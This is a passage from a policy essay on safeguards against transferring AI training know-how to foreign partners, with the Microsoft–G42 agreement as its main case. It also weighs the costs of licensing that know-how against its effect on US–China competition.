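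Universities handle this with routine paperwork. Ohio University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* requires the nationality of every participant and security measures that continue after the project ends. According to the University of Oregon's *Technology Control Plans*, giving a foreign national access to high-performance computing can be enough to require a plan, which everyone on the project must sign. Researchers at Stony Brook should consult the research-security office before changing who works on a project or what those people can access (Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans*). An AI partnership would also need to check such changes in advance, because secondees come and go and engineers often ask for access to another folder during a failed run.

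These plans mainly protect information that the law already controls. Most training know-how is EAR99, so the developer and the group would have to decide for themselves what to protect. They might restrict the data recipe and the logs of failed runs, but share the network settings that the group's engineers need every day. The plan also depends on the people who run it. In 1996, Loral's technology-control manager gave the rocket reviewers the wrong advice.

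### What each safeguard leaves behind

| Safeguard | Transfer it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate repository | Copying the developer's other code and its record of failed experiments | Whatever the shared code reveals, and what engineers who use both repositories say |
| Need-to-know access | Browsing files unrelated to the job | What people hear in meetings and while fixing faults together |
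| Support limited to published material | Disclosure of secret methods | The expert's judgement about which paper applies |
| Exit terms for secondees | Taking files, keeping passwords, moving straight to a competing project | Memory and practised skill |
| Outside audit | Quiet breaches of the other safeguards | Conversations that nobody recorded |

A separate repository probably gives the most protection for the effort. The developer would copy the code the group needs into a new repository without the change history, which records years of abandoned attempts. Someone then has to make every fix twice, once in each copy, which is tedious but manageable.

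Need-to-know access slows work more, because tracing a fault in a training run can require access to several teams' work. A jump in the loss could come from bad text, a faulty chip or a learning rate that is too high. A seconded engineer who can see only the network code can't rule out all three, and the run may stand idle while someone with wider access looks. The developer could give the engineer access to the extra files for a day and record who read them, but the engineer would still remember what was in them.

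Restricting support to published material is less strict than it sounds, because an expert can still help by choosing which material to point to. If the group's engineers ask why their run is slow, the developer's expert can reply with the name of one paper and a page number, disclosing no secret but saving them weeks of reading. The State Department made the same point long ago with its example of the engineer who picks out the right encyclopaedia article.

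Exit terms can at least delay the use of what people remember. The group could promise to keep a returning engineer off its own large training runs for six months, which is about how long the head start from a technique that halves the computing needed lasts. Skill in keeping a big cluster running goes out of date more slowly, so the delay would protect it less. The promise would also be hard to enforce, because the developer would depend on the group to report what its employee was working on.

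An outside auditor can compare the access records with the plan, interview secondees and sit in on a sample of calls. The contract should specify who receives the auditor's report. If only the two partners receive it, and both are happy with how much the developer is teaching, they may not act on an unfavourable finding.

The most effective safeguard is not to teach at all. The developer could train the model itself and hand over the finished weights, so the partner gets a useful product without learning how to make the next one. Many partners would refuse, since learning is part of what they are paying for.

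### Microsoft and G42

The best-known attempt to put such safeguards into a contract is Microsoft's agreement with G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that helped develop the Jais model. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) said that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern security and compliance. Despite its name, the agreement was between the two companies. They had consulted both governments, and each company had to give assurances to its own government.

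Microsoft (2025) describes its agreement with G42 as binding and says it holds both companies to US standards or better in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. Neither company has published the detailed safeguards, but Microsoft executives disclosed some of them to Reuters in May 2024 (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Free Malaysia Today, 2024). G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese firms train models with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London.

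Smith also said that a second phase might include exporting model weights. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, so Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted entry. That would be a sensible way to protect the weights, but it would not stop an engineer from explaining in conversation how Microsoft had trained the model.

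#### Who checks

Microsoft is responsible for much of the checking. It says its compliance system is built around industry practice and auditing standards, but it does not name an outside auditor. Microsoft knows its own technology and has a strong interest in protecting it, but it also owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services, so it would lose money if it caught G42 in a serious breach.

The US government attached conditions to the chip licences for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Microsoft had to keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. Nobody could use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries. As reported, these conditions limit who can enter the building and use the chips, but not what Microsoft's engineers may teach G42's engineers.

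Microsoft is also spreading training skill on purpose. By late 2025 it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers. It had also opened a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. Researchers there specialise in large models and post-training, and had helped outside researchers train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Kenya and other African countries. This work is ordinary and mostly welcome, but a control plan could hardly keep general training skill inside Microsoft while the company is doing it.

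#### Congress objects

Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had not received a full briefing. In July he and John Moolenaar, another committee chairman, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before its partnership with Microsoft went further. In their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), they asked that the assessment cover hardware as well as "so-called intangibles such as research and engineering advancements", which is unusually close to training know-how. They accepted that Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology in the first phase, but wanted much stronger safeguards for the second.

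Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP conceded in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) that the deal could be very good for America, but feared it might give China a back door to American technology. Its staff wanted to question G42 in person. The UAE's ambassador stopped the meetings, according to a committee spokesperson quoted in WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties while drafting the agreement and changed the text in response.

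The strongest allegation against G42 came later, when the *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to Middle East Eye. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the alleged transfer came before Microsoft's investment. If the allegation is true, it is a good reason to doubt G42's earlier controls, but it is not evidence that the 2024 safeguards have failed.

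The Biden administration defended the deal by saying it had pulled G42 away from China. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it pushed out Huawei.

#### The agreement in 2026

G42 has since built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. The State Department acknowledged in April 2026 that it was already operating, and said that G42 and its American partners were exploring a shared monitoring system (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 monitors its data centres closely enough to notice changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. Such monitoring could detect a forbidden training run, but it could not detect someone teaching others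 how to do one.

On 10 July 2026 the US government stopped requiring licences for advanced chips going to G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also lists Microsoft among the approved American companies. Approval for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and under the rule they are expected either to become American companies by then or to apply again. Rules on prohibited uses and listed parties still apply, but BIS will see fewer licence applications and so have fewer chances to attach conditions like the ones Axios reported.

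Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in August in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She cited press reports that Commerce's own staff had warned that technology could reach China, and that the United States had intercepted messages about a Chinese plan to use G42 to steal American algorithms. She also asked whether Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business had influenced the decision. Neither the reports nor her questions establish that G42 passed on anything it received from Microsoft.

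In September, Microsoft announced a technology framework covering the UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia (Combs, 2026, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*). The partnership model is spreading before outsiders can judge how well the first agreement works.

### Why some people want stricter rules

Voluntary safeguards leave much uncovered, so governments could instead require a license to teach AI training know-how. The main argument for licensing is that know-how multiplies the value of chips, so a country that controls only chips loses some of the benefit of its controls.

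Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, gives rough estimates of how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use. Under a policy of doing deals with Beijing, the gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. Under strict enforcement, the 2027 gap doubles from 6 to 12 times. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 times if it grows quickly.

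These are ratios of computing power, and they do not measure how well either side uses it. To include that, divide the gap by however much Chinese methods improve relative to American ones:

effective gap = gap in computing power ÷ relative improvement in methods

If Chinese developers raised their chip utilisation from 25 to 35 per cent while American developers did not improve, a gap of 12 would shrink to about 8.6. If they also learned to reach the same capability with half the computation, it would shrink to 4.3, below the gap of 6 that strict enforcement started from. This is an extreme case because it assumes that every Chinese developer gains as much as the hypothetical team that an adviser helped, and that none knew the methods already. One support contract would have a far smaller effect.

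Not all supporters of chip controls give know-how this much weight. The Hudson Institute lists talent as a factor in the competition but expects computing power to decide it, partly because more computing power lets a developer run more experiments. That is a fair reason to enforce the chip rules first, but also a reason to worry about teaching, which can replace some of those experiments.

### Who would pay for them

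#### Foreign-born researchers

A broad rule would first affect the staff of American laboratories. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI venue. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees will since have become permanent residents or citizens, and the deemed export rule does not apply to them. The figures therefore overstate how many people would need a licence, but they indicate how much American AI research depends on immigrants.

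Most leading Chinese researchers at American institutions seem to stay there. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 who were at such institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still were. If a licence rule made their jobs less attractive, some might take their skill to China in person, and that would be a worse leak than most secondments. Foreign employees have already faced restrictions at Anthropic, where the order against the company briefly shut them out of its newest models in June 2026.

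Figures for China are poorer. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* repeats Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang's claim that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, but calls the precise number debatable. The Hoover Institution's count of DeepSeek's researchers is more detailed but covers only one company.

#### Open science and allied projects

A rule that exempts published work could still discourage publication. Researchers often discuss an idea with colleagues abroad for months before they know whether it is worth a paper, and a cautious company lawyer might tell them to delay those discussions. The Asia Society says critics worry that broad technology controls will split research networks and speed up Chinese self-reliance without a measurable gain in security.

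If the rule applied to every country, as the abandoned control on model weights did, it would hurt allied projects like IBM's work with Rapidus. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can match China's industrial scale only as part of a coalition. It would be awkward to build one while making allies wait about two months for advice, which is the average time BIS takes to process a licence. An exemption for close allies would prevent most of this harm, but it would let a French or Japanese engineer pass the advice on unless the engineer's own government had similar rules.

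#### Free speech

American courts have accepted some controls on technical advice. In 1978 a federal appeals court ruled in the case of Edler Industries, which had been prosecuted after giving French companies technical help with missile components. The court held that the arms rules were constitutional if they covered only information significantly and directly related to weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training and advising listed terrorist organisations, even about peaceful activities, but stressed that people could still speak independently of those groups.

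Controls on publishing have done worse in court. In 1999 a US appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so the ruling never became settled law.

Together, these cases suggest that Congress could probably require a licence to advise a military laboratory or a company on the Entity List. A rule covering any conversation with a foreigner about training models would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because most of that speech has no direct connection to weapons.

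#### Learning it elsewhere

A refused partner can often get help elsewhere. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) puts China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models. A telecommunications group in Jakarta that couldn't get help from California could therefore ask a Chinese developer, although China's draft controls might restrict this if the methods came from one of its largest models. The group could also hire people, and a partnership's access rules don't apply to someone who has left to work for the other side. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* reports that an Emirati general, after first going through a US liaison office, approached technologists who were leaving the Pentagon about military AI jobs.

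Goujon and colleagues still rate the G7 group as dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure. People learn to run very large clusters mostly by running them, so this skill is probably harder to find outside the countries that have the most chips. A narrow rule on hands-on help with large clusters would therefore withhold more hard-to-find know-how than a general rule on training methods, and have fewer drawbacks.

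### Does support keep foreign developers dependent?

Nvidia argues against stricter rules on the grounds that American help ties foreign developers to American technology. According to Rhodium Group's summary, Huang argues that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner and waste an opportunity to keep it dependent on US computing power. Technical support strengthens this dependence. If Nvidia's engineers help a laboratory tune its code for Nvidia's chips, the laboratory would have to redo much of that work to switch to Huawei's. It buys Nvidia's next generation instead, and the US government keeps the option of cutting off its supply.

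The UAE is the best evidence for this. G42's chief executive said in 2023 that the company could not work with both the US and China, and it chose the US. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* explains that US policy relied on foreign governments accepting conditions to get better technology than China could offer at scale. But the UAE has no large chip industry, so it had to depend on a foreign supplier. China has a domestic supplier in Huawei, and Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance whatever Washington does.

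Critics reply that support strengthens the companies it is supposed to hold back. The Cipher Brief reports that they fear American firms are financing Chinese AI that will make those same firms obsolete. When the US government eased restrictions on chip sales in 2025, security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration called the decision "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025).

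The strength of Nvidia's argument depends on what its engineers teach. Low-level code written for an Nvidia chip is of little use on another company's chips, so it does create some dependence on Nvidia. Advice about data, learning rates or recovery from failures works on any hardware, so a laboratory can still use it after switching suppliers. Even chip-specific work can be used more widely than its developers intended, as when Huawei drew on methods that DeepSeek had developed for Nvidia chips.
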